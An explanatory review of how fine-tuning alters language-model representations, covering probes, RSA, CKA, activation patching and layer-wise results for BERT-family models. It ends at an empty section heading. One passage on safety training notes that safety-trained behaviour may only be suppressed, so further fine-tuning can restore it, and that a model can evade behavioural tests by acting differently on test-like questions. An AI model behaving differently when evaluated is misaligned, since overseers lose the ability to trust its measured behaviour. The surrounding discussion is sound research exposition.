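# How fine-tuning changes the semantic organisation of language models: evidence from task vectors and representation analysis

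## What counts as keeping, changing or destroying semantic organisation?

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already learned from a large, general body of text. Developers use it to turn a model that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions, or to improve a model at a narrower job such as sorting legal documents. The pre-trained model, before any fine-tuning, is called the base model. It represents words and sentences as lists of numbers, and the lists for "dog" and "cat" are more similar to each other than either is to the list for "bus". Semantic organisation is the pattern of distances, clusters and directions by which a model encodes meaning. Researchers often conclude that fine-tuning changes this pattern without destroying it. Whether that is right depends a good deal on what counts as destroying it, and researchers have tested several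 different things under that description.

### From text to hidden states

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token in a table to get a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. At this stage, "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about rivers as in one about loans. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has an attention part, which mixes in information from other tokens (so "river" can alter the vector for "bank"), and a feed-forward part, which processes each token's vector separately.

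Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes an update and adds it on, a step that *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{feed-forward}}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the token's vector after layer $\ell$. This running total is the hidden state, or representation, and every token has one at every layer. After the last layer a final matrix converts the hidden state into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. Most current models predict the next token from the ones before it. BERT, an older Google model on which much of the early work on fine-tuning rests, takes in the whole sentence and fills in masked words.

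Because each layer adds to the hidden state, information that enters early can persist to the end, and it disappears only if a later layer adds something that cancels or overwhelms it.

### What training does to the weights

A model's weights are the numbers that define its layers' computations. Pre-training adjusts them repeatedly, each time slightly raising the probability that the model assigns to the token that came next in the training text. Fine-tuning continues adjusting the pre-trained weights on a smaller or more specific dataset. Subtracting the pre-trained weights from the fine-tuned ones gives a task vector. At both stages, the training objective usually scores only the model's outputs. It places no direct constraint on the hidden states, so any effect on how they organise meaning is a side effect.

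Fine-tuning methods differ in which weights they change. Full fine-tuning updates all of them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them, written as the product of two thin matrices. For a weight matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns, full fine-tuning trains $mn$ numbers and LoRA trains $r(m+n)$, where $r$ is the rank of the correction (*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, 2024). For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains about 65,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

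Frozen weights alone are not evidence that fine-tuning has preserved a model's representations. A review, *Low-Rank Adaptation for Foundation Models* (2025), credits them with reducing catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities as a network learns new ones. Removing the adapter also recovers the base model. But while the adapter is in place, the model computes with the sum of the frozen weights and the adapter's correction, which can produce quite different hidden states.

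Fine-tuning methods also differ in the training signal they use. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply prompts with good answers, and the model learns to predict those answers token by token, much as in pre-training. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, a scoring rule grades them, and the updates make high-scoring answers more probable. The scoring rule might be an automatic check on a maths result or a second model that has learned human preferences. Either method can use full updates or adapters. Post-training means all the training, of both kinds, that turns a base model into an assistant.

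### Four senses of semantic organisation

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) reviews what philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists mean when they say that a brain or a network "represents" something. It distinguishes four properties of an internal state: the state may carry information, the information may be relevant to the system's goals, it may be in a format that later processing could use, and the state may actually affect what the system does. A state can have the first three properties without the fourth. Much of the disagreement about fine-tuning comes from treating evidence of one property as evidence of another, so it helps to define "semantic organisation" in terms of particular tests.

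The most familiar test is whether information can be read from a model's hidden states. Researchers freeze the model, collect hidden states for labelled inputs and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the labels, such as a word's part of speech or whether a statement is true. If the probe succeeds on new inputs, the hidden states carry that information in a form that a simple classifier can extract.

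A second sense concerns the relative distances between meanings across thousands of pairs, such as whether "dog" is nearer to "cat" than to "bus". Similarity measures compare two models using a single score. They need no labels, and they cover whatever the hidden states encode instead of one property at a time. But they weight every difference by its size, so a large change in something irrelevant to meaning, such as a word's position in its sentence, can outweigh a small change in something that matters.

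A third sense concerns directions, which are vectors in representation space along which one property varies. For example, researchers can estimate a direction for truth by subtracting the average hidden state for false statements from the average for true ones. In a technique called steering, they then add a multiple of this vector to the hidden states while the model runs. If the outputs shift as predicted, the direction has a causal role in the model's behaviour, which no probe can establish.

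The last and most detailed sense concerns whether the fine-tuned model still has the same features and circuit components, connected in the same way. A feature is a property that the model represents, usually modelled as a direction that is active on some inputs and inactive on others. A circuit is the set of components that compute a feature and carry its effect to the output.

Baker and colleagues class linear probes and comparisons of pairwise distances as tests of usability, and reserve the word "use" for what interventions can show. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses a stricter view from philosophy, Harding's proposal that a pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property and the system uses that information for its task. By that standard, a model that stopped using a distinction would no longer represent it, even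 if a probe could still read it perfectly. The looser usage common in machine learning, in which any hidden state is a representation, is better here because it leaves the question of use to experiment.

### Five possible outcomes

Suppose each of a model's hidden states had only two numbers, so that each word was a point on a page. Dog and cat are on the left, and car and bus are on the right. Larger things are higher on the page, so dog is above cat and bus is above car. The horizontal gap between animals and vehicles is wide, while the vertical gap between large and small things is narrow. We then fine-tune the model to sort things by size.

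The points might stay where they were, with the later layers responding to them as before. That is the plain case of structure kept.

The sheet might instead stretch vertically and shrink horizontally, until dog lies nearer to bus than to cat. Fine-tuning has then re-weighted the structure, but both distinctions are still there, and the old rule "left means animal" still sorts all four words correctly. A researcher who looked only at nearest neighbours would mistake this for a drastic reorganisation.

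The sheet might instead make a quarter turn anticlockwise. Every distance stays the same, but the animals now lie at the bottom, and the rule "left means animal" picks out dog and bus. A new rule, "bottom means animal", works perfectly because the structure is still there, in different coordinates.

In another case the points do not move, but the later layers now respond only to their height. Dog and bus are still in different places on the sheet, but the model no longer uses that difference and gives the same answer for both.

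Finally, the sheet might collapse sideways into a vertical line, so that dog lands on the same point as bus, and cat on the same point as car. This is erasure, because no rule can now separate animals from vehicles by their positions.

Each outcome leaves a different trace in each of the four senses:

| Outcome | Information read out | Relative distances | Steering directions | Features and circuits |
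|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | The base model's probe still works | Unchanged | The same push has the same effect | Same features, same connections |
| Re-weighted | The old probe works, with a wider or narrower margin | Some gaps grow, others shrink | The same direction has a stronger or weaker effect | Same features, with more or less influence |
| Moved | The old probe fails; a newly trained one works | Unchanged, if the move is a pure rotation | The old direction fails; a re-estimated one works | Each feature has a counterpart along a new direction |
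| Present but unused | A probe works | Unchanged | An ordinary push has no effect on the output | The feature is active, but its route to the output is weak or broken |
| Erased | No probe beats a suitable baseline | The gap closes | No direction produces the effect | The feature has no counterpart |

Real models don't always fit neatly into the table's categories. Re-weighting and erasure differ only in degree. If the representations of dog and bus end up very close together, a sensitive enough probe can still separate them, as long as ordinary variation between contexts doesn't hide the gap. A distinction counts as "unused" if the later layers have stopped responding to it, or if they still respond but the signal is too weak to change the output. In the second case, strengthening the signal brings the behaviour back. Each outcome applies to one distinction at one layer, so the same model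 can keep syntax, re-weight sentiment and lose some detail of word meaning in its last few layers while the middle layers still hold it.

Fine-tuning can also give a model a new ability by making it use a distinction that was already represented but unused. Baker and colleagues point out that adapting a model to a new task requires only that the right information be present in a usable format, whether or not the original model used it.

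### Why behaviour cannot separate "unused" from "erased"

The model that responds only to height and the model whose sheet has collapsed give identical answers for all four words, so a test that looks only at answers cannot tell them apart. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, make the same point about evaluation scores, arguing that a drop in performance does not prove that the information behind it has left the hidden states. A small change to the later layers, or an unusual prompt that engages another route to the output, could make the first model distinguish dog from bus again, whereas the second would have to relearn the distinction from examples.

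This problem has practical consequences for safety training. Developers fine-tune models to stop them from helping with weapons or deceiving users, and they judge the result mostly by the models' answers. If the training only blocked the expression of a tendency, further fine-tuning might unblock it, and anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public. A model can also defeat any behavioural measurement, however capable the judge, by behaving differently on questions that look like tests. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) acknowledges this weakness in its own method.

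The same distinction arises in machine unlearning, which tries to make models forget chosen material. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) treat removing information from a model and suppressing its outputs as different goals, and argue that nobody can find and delete a fact in a model's weights the way one deletes a row from a database. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning methods, defends suppression as the pragmatic choice because complete and irreversible erasure is hard to guarantee. That defence is reasonable where the developer controls the weights and can filter the outputs, but much weaker where outsiders can resume training.

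Safety training aims to change a tendency rather than remove information, so erasing a concept may be the wrong goal. A model has to recognise a request about poison to refuse to help a poisoner, so erasing the concept would undermine the refusal. Training should instead remove the route from the concept to the harmful answer. A probe that still finds "this request is harmful" in the hidden states therefore shows very little about whether the tendency survives. Steering and circuit analysis give more direct evidence, because they can show whether someone can reactivate the old route.

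Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, require that a recovered detector respond to inputs that contain the feature and not to inputs that lack it. If a push makes the toy model call everything an animal, including a bus, it has not recovered a detector. Samanta and colleagues also caution that a failed probe does not prove that information is absent, since it may persist in a form that the probe cannot extract.

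### The thesis under test

In *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020) asked whether linguistic features are "preserved, reinforced, or forgotten" as a model learns a new task, and whether features that a fine-tuned model seems not to rely on are gone entirely or just not always used. The answer that has since become common, and the thesis under test here, is that fine-tuning modifies the organisation that pre-training built but does not destroy it. In terms of the five outcomes, the thesis is that ordinary fine-tuning keeps, re-weights, moves or stops using the base model's distinctions, but seldom erases them.

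A large network nearly always retains some trace of what it learned, so if any trace counts as survival, no experiment could count against the thesis that semantic organisation survives fine-tuning. Testing the thesis therefore requires a baseline. Merchant and colleagues used two. They trained the same probes on BERT's word vectors before any layer had added context, and on a network of the same design with random weights. Probes can do respectably on either, partly because a probe can memorise which words are animals. A fine-tuned model whose score fell to that level would have lost what pre-training contributed, even if the score were well above zero.

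Several results would count against the thesis. Newly trained probes, including non-linear ones, might fall to baseline accuracy at every layer for properties that the base model encoded. Distances between concepts unrelated to the fine-tuning data might no longer correspond to the base model's distances, even after allowing for rotation and rescaling. Steering directions might stop working, with no replacements available. Or the fine-tuned model might need as many examples to relearn a distinction as a model that never had it. The word "modifies" would be in doubt if new behaviour depended mainly on features with no counterpart in the base model, because fine-tuning would then be building new structure, even if the old structure remained.

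All of these comparisons need the base model as a reference. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* that analysing the updated model alone cannot show whether a feature was there before. They also ask for control runs, because almost any further training would cause some drift, regardless of the particular data. The severity of the training matters too. If an extreme learning rate erased one distinction, that would mark a limit of the thesis, whereas losing many unrelated distinctions under ordinary settings would refute it.

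## How are the representations of two models compared?

Researchers compare a base model with its fine-tuned version by measuring how the hidden states for many inputs relate to one another within each model, or by testing what the hidden states can be used for. These tests involve reading a property from the states with a probe or inserting one model's states into the other. Researchers use these methods because running the same sentence through both models and subtracting one hidden state from the other can mislead when the structure has only moved, as in the toy sheet's quarter turn.

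### Representational similarity analysis

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) comes from neuroscience, where researchers use it to compare activity across brain areas, individuals and species. To compare two language models, researchers run the same inputs through both and collect the hidden states at one layer. For each model, they compute the similarity between the hidden states of every pair of inputs, which gives a table with one row and one column per input. The RSA score is the correlation between the two tables. Merchant and colleagues used 5,000 tokens, or about 12.5 million pairs, and measured similarity by the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which runs from 1 (same direction) to −1 (opposite directions).

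For example, the toy sheet could have dog at (−2, 1), cat at (−2, −1), bus at (2, 1) and car at (2, −1), so that the gap between animals and vehicles is twice the gap between large and small things. The cosine is 0.6 for dog and cat, −0.6 for dog and bus, and −1 for dog and car. The other three pairs repeat those values. If fine-tuning erases size, so that dog and cat share one point and bus and car share another, the three cosines become 1, −1 and −1. The correlation between the old and new cosines is still 0.97, even though dog and cat can no longer be told apart.

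Representational similarity analysis (RSA) tests semantic organisation in the sense of relative distances. When it uses cosine similarity, rotating or enlarging all the points about the origin changes no angle, so the score between the original and transformed sets is still 1. Cosine similarity also does not depend on the vectors' lengths. It does depend on where the origin lies, so moving every point by the same amount can change the score even though the distances between points stay the same.

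### Centred kernel alignment

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA) as a better way to compare neural networks. It too compares two tables of pairwise similarities. But it starts by subtracting the average hidden state from every hidden state, which removes the dependence on the origin, and it uses dot products instead of cosines, so longer vectors count for more. Let $X$ be the centred matrix of hidden states from one model, with one row per input, and $Y$ the matrix from the other. The usual version, linear CKA, is

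$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F \,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A survey, *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025), gives a geometric reading of the formula. Write out each table of similarities as one long list of numbers, and CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two lists. It runs from 0 to 1, and rotation and uniform scaling leave it unchanged.

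The toy points already average to zero. For them, $X^\top X$ has 16 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its size is $\sqrt{16^2+4^2}\approx 16.49$. If fine-tuning erases size, the second column of $Y$ is all zeros, and the only non-zero entry left in $Y^\top X$ and in $Y^\top Y$ is 16. The score is then

$$\frac{16^2}{16.49\times 16}\approx 0.97$$

The same arithmetic gives the other rows of this table:

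| Change to the sheet | CKA | RSA | What a new probe can still read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarter turn | 1.00 | 1.00 | Both distinctions |
| Horizontal gap doubled | 0.98 | 0.98 | Both distinctions |
| Horizontal gap halved, vertical gap doubled | 0.47 | −0.04 | Both distinctions |
| Size erased | 0.97 | 0.97 | Animal or vehicle only |
| Animal–vehicle difference erased | 0.24 | −0.28 | Size only |

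Losing the size distinction completely lowers the score about as much as doubling the horizontal gap, even though doubling the gap removes no distinction. A re-weighting that keeps both distinctions scores far lower than the loss of one of them. The score can therefore stay high when a minor distinction has been lost completely, and a low score doesn't mean that any distinction has been lost.

This happens because linear CKA weights directions by their variance, as Kornblith and colleagues show by rewriting the formula. In the toy sheet, the squared horizontal coordinates (animal–vehicle) add up to 16 and the squared vertical ones (size) add up to 4. The formula squares these totals, so the animal–vehicle difference counts for 256 and size for 16. If size had only a tenth of the variance of the animal–vehicle difference, erasing it would leave CKA at 0.995.

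Kornblith and colleagues wanted this weighting because, they argue, the high-variance directions are consistent across networks that start from different random weights. The main alternative was an older statistic, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which matches up directions in the two spaces without regard to their variance. Its score does not change under any invertible linear transformation, including uneven stretching. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure with this property gives the same result for any two representations that have at least as many dimensions as there are inputs, provided the inputs' vectors are linearly independent. Hidden states are often thousands of numbers long, so a CCA comparison over a few hundred prompts would be useless.

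They also trained ten image-recognition networks of identical design from different random starts, and tested how often each measure picked the corresponding layer as a layer's closest match in another network. Linear CKA did so 99.3 percent of the time, while no CCA-based measure did better than 15.1 percent. Among transformers, though, every measure they tried did reasonably well, and a version of CCA was slightly ahead of linear CKA. The most striking evidence for CKA therefore comes from image networks rather than language models.

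### Probes

Researchers can compare two models by training a new probe on each model's representations and scoring both probes on held-out examples. A linear probe divides the space with a flat boundary. If fine-tuning rotates the space or stretches it unevenly, some flat boundary still separates the same points, so the new probe does as well as before unless the gap between classes has become too narrow for training to find that boundary. Probes test whether information can be read out, and they detect the erasures that barely change CKA or RSA scores.

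The best-known weakness of probes is that they can learn the task themselves. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe learning that the vector for "walk" goes with the label "verb", which only requires it to recognise the word. Hewitt and Liang proposed a check in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In a control task, the researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, which stays the same wherever the word occurs. The labels mean nothing, so a probe that predicts them has memorised them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks at predicting parts of speech and were more selective, which is one reason researchers still prefer them.

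*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a problem with this reasoning. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48 percent on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.8 points below its score on the real ones. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that a representation may still contain the information needed to predict random labels, because hidden states encode which word they belong to and the random labels depend on the word. Low selectivity is therefore inconclusive, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, also treats it that way.

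More recent work designs controls to rule out a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would recover the answer when patched into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could have scored well from position alone. The control therefore shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes scored higher than the control, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

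Fine-tuning studies use the same type of probe on both models, so the probe has the same capacity to memorise in each case, and a drop in accuracy between the models is hard to attribute to the probe. A finding of no change is less secure, because an expressive enough probe could learn the task itself and reach the same accuracy on both models even if fine-tuning had removed information from the representations.

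### Transferring probes, directions and activations

Even a perfectly selective probe does not show that the model uses the information the probe detects. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022) reviews this and other shortcomings of the method, but this one matters most for fine-tuning. Merchant and colleagues found that syntax remained readable in fine-tuned BERT models that other studies had found to rely on crude shortcuts. Transfer tests partly address the problem. Researchers take a probe, a direction or a set of activations from one model and use it in the other.

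Researchers can compare two models by training a probe on the base model and applying it to the fine-tuned model without retraining. If fine-tuning rotates the representations, this transferred probe can score much worse, while the score of a new probe trained on the fine-tuned model is unaffected. Both scores are therefore needed to tell a distinction that has moved from one that may be gone. The transferred probe reads the representations without changing them, so it tests whether a distinction is still encoded in the same coordinates, but not whether the model uses it.

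Transferring a steering direction tests whether the fine-tuned model still uses the direction as the base model did. Researchers add the base model's direction to the fine-tuned model's hidden states and check whether the answers change as they did in the base model. They also need to measure the effect of a direction estimated afresh in the fine-tuned model. Without that comparison, a weak result could mean either that the direction has moved or that the later layers no longer respond to it.

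In activation patching, both models process the same prompt, and the researcher overwrites one model's hidden state at a chosen layer with the other's, then lets the computation continue. Ciaperoni and colleagues did this with a Qwen2.5 chat model of half a billion parameters that they had fine-tuned on harmful medical advice. On 93 prompts describing emergencies, the fine-tuned model recommended urgent care less often than the original. Patching the original model's hidden state into the fine-tuned model at the third-to-last layer raised this rate by 11.8 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 2.2 to 20.4). The reverse patch lowered the original model's rate by 18.3 points.

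In the controls, patching the third layer from the bottom gave no significant recovery, and the late patch did not significantly raise the rate in a placebo model fine-tuned in the same way on correct medical advice. This is good evidence that the late hidden states carry the difference in behaviour. It doesn't show that the third-to-last layer created the difference, because the patched state contains everything the original model had computed up to that point. It also doesn't identify a particular feature, because the patch replaces the whole vector. The "original" model was already an assistant, so the experiment compares two stages of fine-tuning and leaves out the base model.

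Patching works only if both models use compatible coordinates. Where they don't, researchers can join the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small trained layer, a technique called model stitching. If the combined network still performs the task, the late layers can use the early layers' representations. The joining layer can undo a rotation between the two models' coordinates, so stitching can succeed where patching fails. But a powerful enough joining layer could perform part of the task itself, a problem that also arises with expressive probes. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compared stitching with CKA on image-recognition networks. It found that the two could give considerably different results, and that CKA values were harder to interpret because they have no intuitive meaning.

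### How reliable are similarity scores?

CKA is still one of the most widely used of these measures, and studies of fine-tuning rely on it heavily. It depends on a few directions in real models as much as it does in the toy example. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* (Liu, Hsiung and colleagues, 2025) measured CKA between neighbouring layers of Llama 2 chat models. In the 7-billion-parameter model, its rises and falls closely followed changes in the three directions of highest variance on four of five datasets, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.95. On the fifth dataset the correlation was 0.41, and a fourth direction was needed to explain the pattern. The match disappeared when Liu and colleagues widened the comparison to the top ten directions. They compared layers within one model, but the formula is the same for comparing a base model with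 its fine-tuned version.

Directions outside those few can matter a great deal. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) deleted low-variance directions from networks' representations and found that CKA hardly changed, even when the deletion clearly reduced a probe's accuracy.

Some researchers regard this stability as an advantage. *POUR* (2025), which presents an unlearning method, proves that mild uneven stretching changes CKA only slightly, and argues that this protects comparisons from random variation in training. That is fair if the question is whether two models are broadly alike. *AttnDiff* (2026), for example, uses CKA to decide whether one language model derives from another. It proves that if the table of similarities changes by a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its overall size, CKA falls by at most $2\varepsilon^2$. A 10 percent change can lower the score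 by no more than 0.02, whereas unrelated model families differ by nearly 100 percent, so the two cases are easy to tell apart.

The same bound makes small losses hard to detect with CKA. *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026), which studies how instructions placed before a conversation alter a model's computation, similarly finds that small changes affect CKA only through their squares. It counts a layer as affected when CKA falls below 0.95. That threshold may suit its purpose, but a layer that had lost the size distinction in the toy example would count as unaffected.

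CKA can also be far too low. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved that moving a single point far enough away lowers the score even if nothing else changes. In the toy sheet, CKA falls towards 0.40 as dog moves further away. With tens of thousands of inputs, the limit is close to zero. They also showed that CKA can fall sharply when a whole group of points shifts, even if the same boundary still separates the groups with the same margins. If the next layer's weights are perpendicular to the shift, it has no effect on what the network does. Finally, they optimised networks to produce high or low CKA scores almost at will, with little change in behaviour.

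Fine-tuning is not normally done to manipulate a similarity score, so outliers are a more practical concern than deliberate manipulation. Davari and colleagues point to earlier work in which a few dominant inputs produced the high similarity reported between the later layers of large networks. Adding enough irrelevant noise to one of two otherwise identical representations can also push CKA close to zero when there are many inputs, as *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows.

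Using too few inputs causes the opposite error, making unrelated models look similar. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so each input's representation is similar only to itself. Two unrelated random networks then produce almost the same table of similarities, and CKA approaches 1. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) recommends a debiased version of CKA to correct this. Even with many inputs, two models may have similar tables partly because the inputs themselves are similar, as when two sentences share most of their words.

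The similarity function in CKA can be given an adjustable width, with a narrow width giving more weight to close neighbours. Kornblith and colleagues mostly found the same results with this version as with linear CKA. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), a study of vision models, found close agreement at a moderate width but much weaker agreement at a narrow one. Comparing near neighbours can therefore give a different result from comparing the overall layout, and research on word meaning is often concerned with the near neighbours.

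Another option is orthogonal Procrustes analysis, which rotates one set of points to fit the other as closely as possible and then measures the remaining distance. *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a 2023 survey, reports that on BERT and on an image network this distance generally tracked differences in behaviour better than CKA did. In the other comparisons the survey covers, no measure was consistently best. Kornblith and colleagues conceded in 2019 that the problem is ill-defined, because it isn't clear which aspects of a representation a similarity score should focus on, and later work has mostly supported them.

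CKA is still useful for deciding which layers to examine. In the medical-advice experiment, Ciaperoni and colleagues used it to choose which layer to patch, then based their causal claim on the patching results rather than the CKA score. The ranking of layers was very stable, with layer-by-layer profiles correlating at 0.99 across three fine-tuning runs and again when the researchers paraphrased the prompts.

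### Baselines for a fair comparison

Any of these scores needs a reference point. Merchant and colleagues found that a probe scored about 84 out of 100 at identifying parts of speech even on a baseline with random weights, compared with 97.5 on pre-trained BERT.

Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, build this baseline into their measure. They call information "decodable" if a probe can extract it from a frozen model, and "emergent" from pre-training only if the probe also does better than it would on an untrained network with the same trainable parts. Their task was to find who did what to whom in a sentence, and their score is

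$$E = \frac{\text{frozen} - \text{random}}{\text{fully fine-tuned} - \text{random}}$$

In Griffiths and Musolesi's largest model, which has about 57 million parameters outside its embeddings, the random network scored 26.1, the frozen pre-trained one 44.7 and the fully fine-tuned one 65.8. $E$ is therefore 0.47, which means pre-training had already supplied nearly half of the achievable gain. Dividing 44.7 by 65.8 would have given about two-thirds. The method carries over to larger models, but the exact proportion may not, because these models are tiny by current standards and Griffiths and Musolesi let the token embeddings train even in the "frozen" condition.

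Interpreting a comparison also requires knowing how much scores vary when nothing of interest has changed. Merchant and colleagues found that probe scores varied by about 0.5 points when they retrained the probe, 0.7 when they repeated the fine-tuning and 1.0 when they repeated the pre-training, so a half-point drop after fine-tuning is not evidence of loss. For RSA, they repeated BERT's pre-training three times and averaged the results, because the scores can reflect quirks unrelated to behaviour. The equivalent check for CKA is to compare two fine-tuning runs that differ only in their random seed. If they differ from each other as much as either differs from the base model, much of the measured change may have little to do with what the model learned from the data.

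The choice of inputs can also change the result. Merchant and colleagues compared their models on held-out examples from the fine-tuning task and on random Wikipedia sentences, which resemble BERT's pre-training data. Because the task examples were pairs of texts, they also tested single sentences from the same datasets to rule out an effect of format. The representations had changed much more on the task's own examples. With only Wikipedia sentences, they would have underestimated how much fine-tuning changed the model, and with only task data, they would have overestimated how far the change spread.

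## Which layers does fine-tuning change most?

Researchers who compare hidden states before and after fine-tuning nearly always find the biggest differences in the last few layers. They first saw this in BERT, and it holds in more recent models. But the comparison doesn't single out the layers whose weights changed most, because a hidden state is a running total. Let $d_\ell$ be the difference between the two models' hidden states after layer $\ell$, and $u_i$ the difference between the updates that their $i$-th layers add. Ignoring the rescaling that many models apply between layers,

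$$d_\ell = d_0 + u_1 + u_2 + \dots + u_\ell$$

where $d_0$ is any difference in the initial token vectors. If fine-tuning alters what layer 5 adds, the alteration is still in the total at layer 12 unless a later layer cancels it. Layer 12 may also add something different merely because its input has changed, even if its own weights are the same as before. A low similarity score at layer 12 therefore shows that the two models have diverged by that point, but not where the divergence began.

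### How deep the change goes in BERT

Merchant and colleagues fine-tuned the 12-layer version of BERT on three tasks. In MNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. In SQuAD, it marks the answer to a question in a Wikipedia passage. In dependency parsing, it identifies which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. They then used RSA on tokens from Wikipedia sentences to compare each layer of the fine-tuned models with the same layer of the base model.

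The layers nearest the input hardly changed on any task. After fine-tuning on MNLI, similarity to the base model was still 0.84 at the second-to-last layer. After fine-tuning on SQuAD, the model stayed close to the base model through layer 7 and then diverged steeply. Fine-tuning on parsing changed the most layers, from layer 4 or 5 upwards.

Part of the contrast may come from which of BERT's final hidden states each task uses. The MNLI classifier uses only the state of a special token at the start of the input, while SQuAD and parsing use the states of all the words. Merchant and colleagues sampled tokens at random, so most of the MNLI tokens they compared had final states that the classifier did not use. They did discount the output layer because it is especially sensitive to the form of the answer, which is a related problem, but the same effect could extend a layer or two further down.

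The 0.84 also applies only to Wikipedia sentences. On the tasks' own text, the representations changed much more, again mostly in the top layers. Memorised examples can't explain this difference, since training text and unseen text gave similar scores. Subject and style can't fully explain it either, because SQuAD's passages also come from Wikipedia. The presence of a question is a likelier explanation, and the scores followed a similar trend when the input was a SQuAD question on its own.

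Similarity scores can't show whether a task needed the changes, so Merchant and colleagues also measured performance in two tests. In one, they froze the bottom layers at their pre-trained weights and fine-tuned the rest. MNLI accuracy held up until the freeze reached the last two layers. SQuAD scores fell significantly once three or fewer layers were free to change, and parsing scores fell with even fewer layers frozen. In the other test, they removed the top layers and fine-tuned what was left. Three layers were enough to come close to the full model on MNLI and five on SQuAD, while parsing needed more. However, the caption to their graph gives about layer 6 for both MNLI and SQuAD.

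When all layers are trained, most of the visible change happens in the upper ones, but the two tests suggest that the task only partly determines this. The upper layers can learn MNLI while the lower ones are frozen, and a model with its upper layers removed can learn it nearly as well.

Fine-tuning BERT for parsing changes deeper parts of the model, which is surprising because probes can already recover a good deal of grammar from the base model. Merchant and colleagues hypothesise that working out a parse tree takes several layers of processing, so improving the result requires changing those deeper parts.

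### Late layers that change a lot and do little

Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, extended the comparison to twelve tasks and three relatives of BERT (RoBERTa, ALBERT and ELECTRA). They used CKA on the classifier token to compare each layer with its counterpart and with every other layer.

In the untuned ALBERT, similarity declined gradually with the distance between layers. After fine-tuning on a small entailment dataset, the layers split into two blocks, roughly the first 10 and the last 14, and layers were very similar only within their own block. The early block still resembled the base model, but the late block resembled none of its layers. Two fine-tuning runs with different random seeds produced similar late blocks, so the new representation depends more on the task than on chance. RoBERTa showed the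 same pattern, often more sharply, on nearly every task.

If the late layers are all alike, most of them can't be adding much. Phang and colleagues tested this by feeding an intermediate hidden state straight to the trained output layer, with no further training. RoBERTa, fine-tuned to tell positive from negative Yelp reviews, scored 95.5 without its top four layers and 96.1 with them. These four layers are among those that differ most from the base model, yet they added only about half a point. This can happen because the hidden state is a running total. Once the answer has been computed, it stays in the hidden state, so every later layer looks very different from the base model even if it adds almost nothing. The change in the middle of the network was essential, however, because a new output layer trained on the base model's intermediate states did much worse.

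CKA can exaggerate blocks of this kind. *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (2022) traces blocks in other very deep networks to a single direction that accounts for much of the variance in every layer of the block. In a two-way classification task, that direction might encode little more than the answer, and finer distinctions could differ from layer to layer without lowering the CKA score. Blocks also aren't unique to fine-tuned models. *CAST* (2025), a general study of what transformer layers do, found three blocks: early, middle and late. The evidence from Phang and colleagues is stronger than CKA blocks alone, because they used the untuned model as a control and could remove layers with little loss of performance.

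ELECTRA was the exception, with no clear blocks on most tasks. Its performance dropped quickly when Phang and colleagues removed even one or two layers and retrained the output layer. RoBERTa and ALBERT fill in masked words in pre-training, as BERT does, whereas ELECTRA learns to spot words that have been swapped for others. Phang and colleagues suspect this difference in pre-training explains ELECTRA's results, but they did not test it.

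### GPT-2, T5 and more recent models

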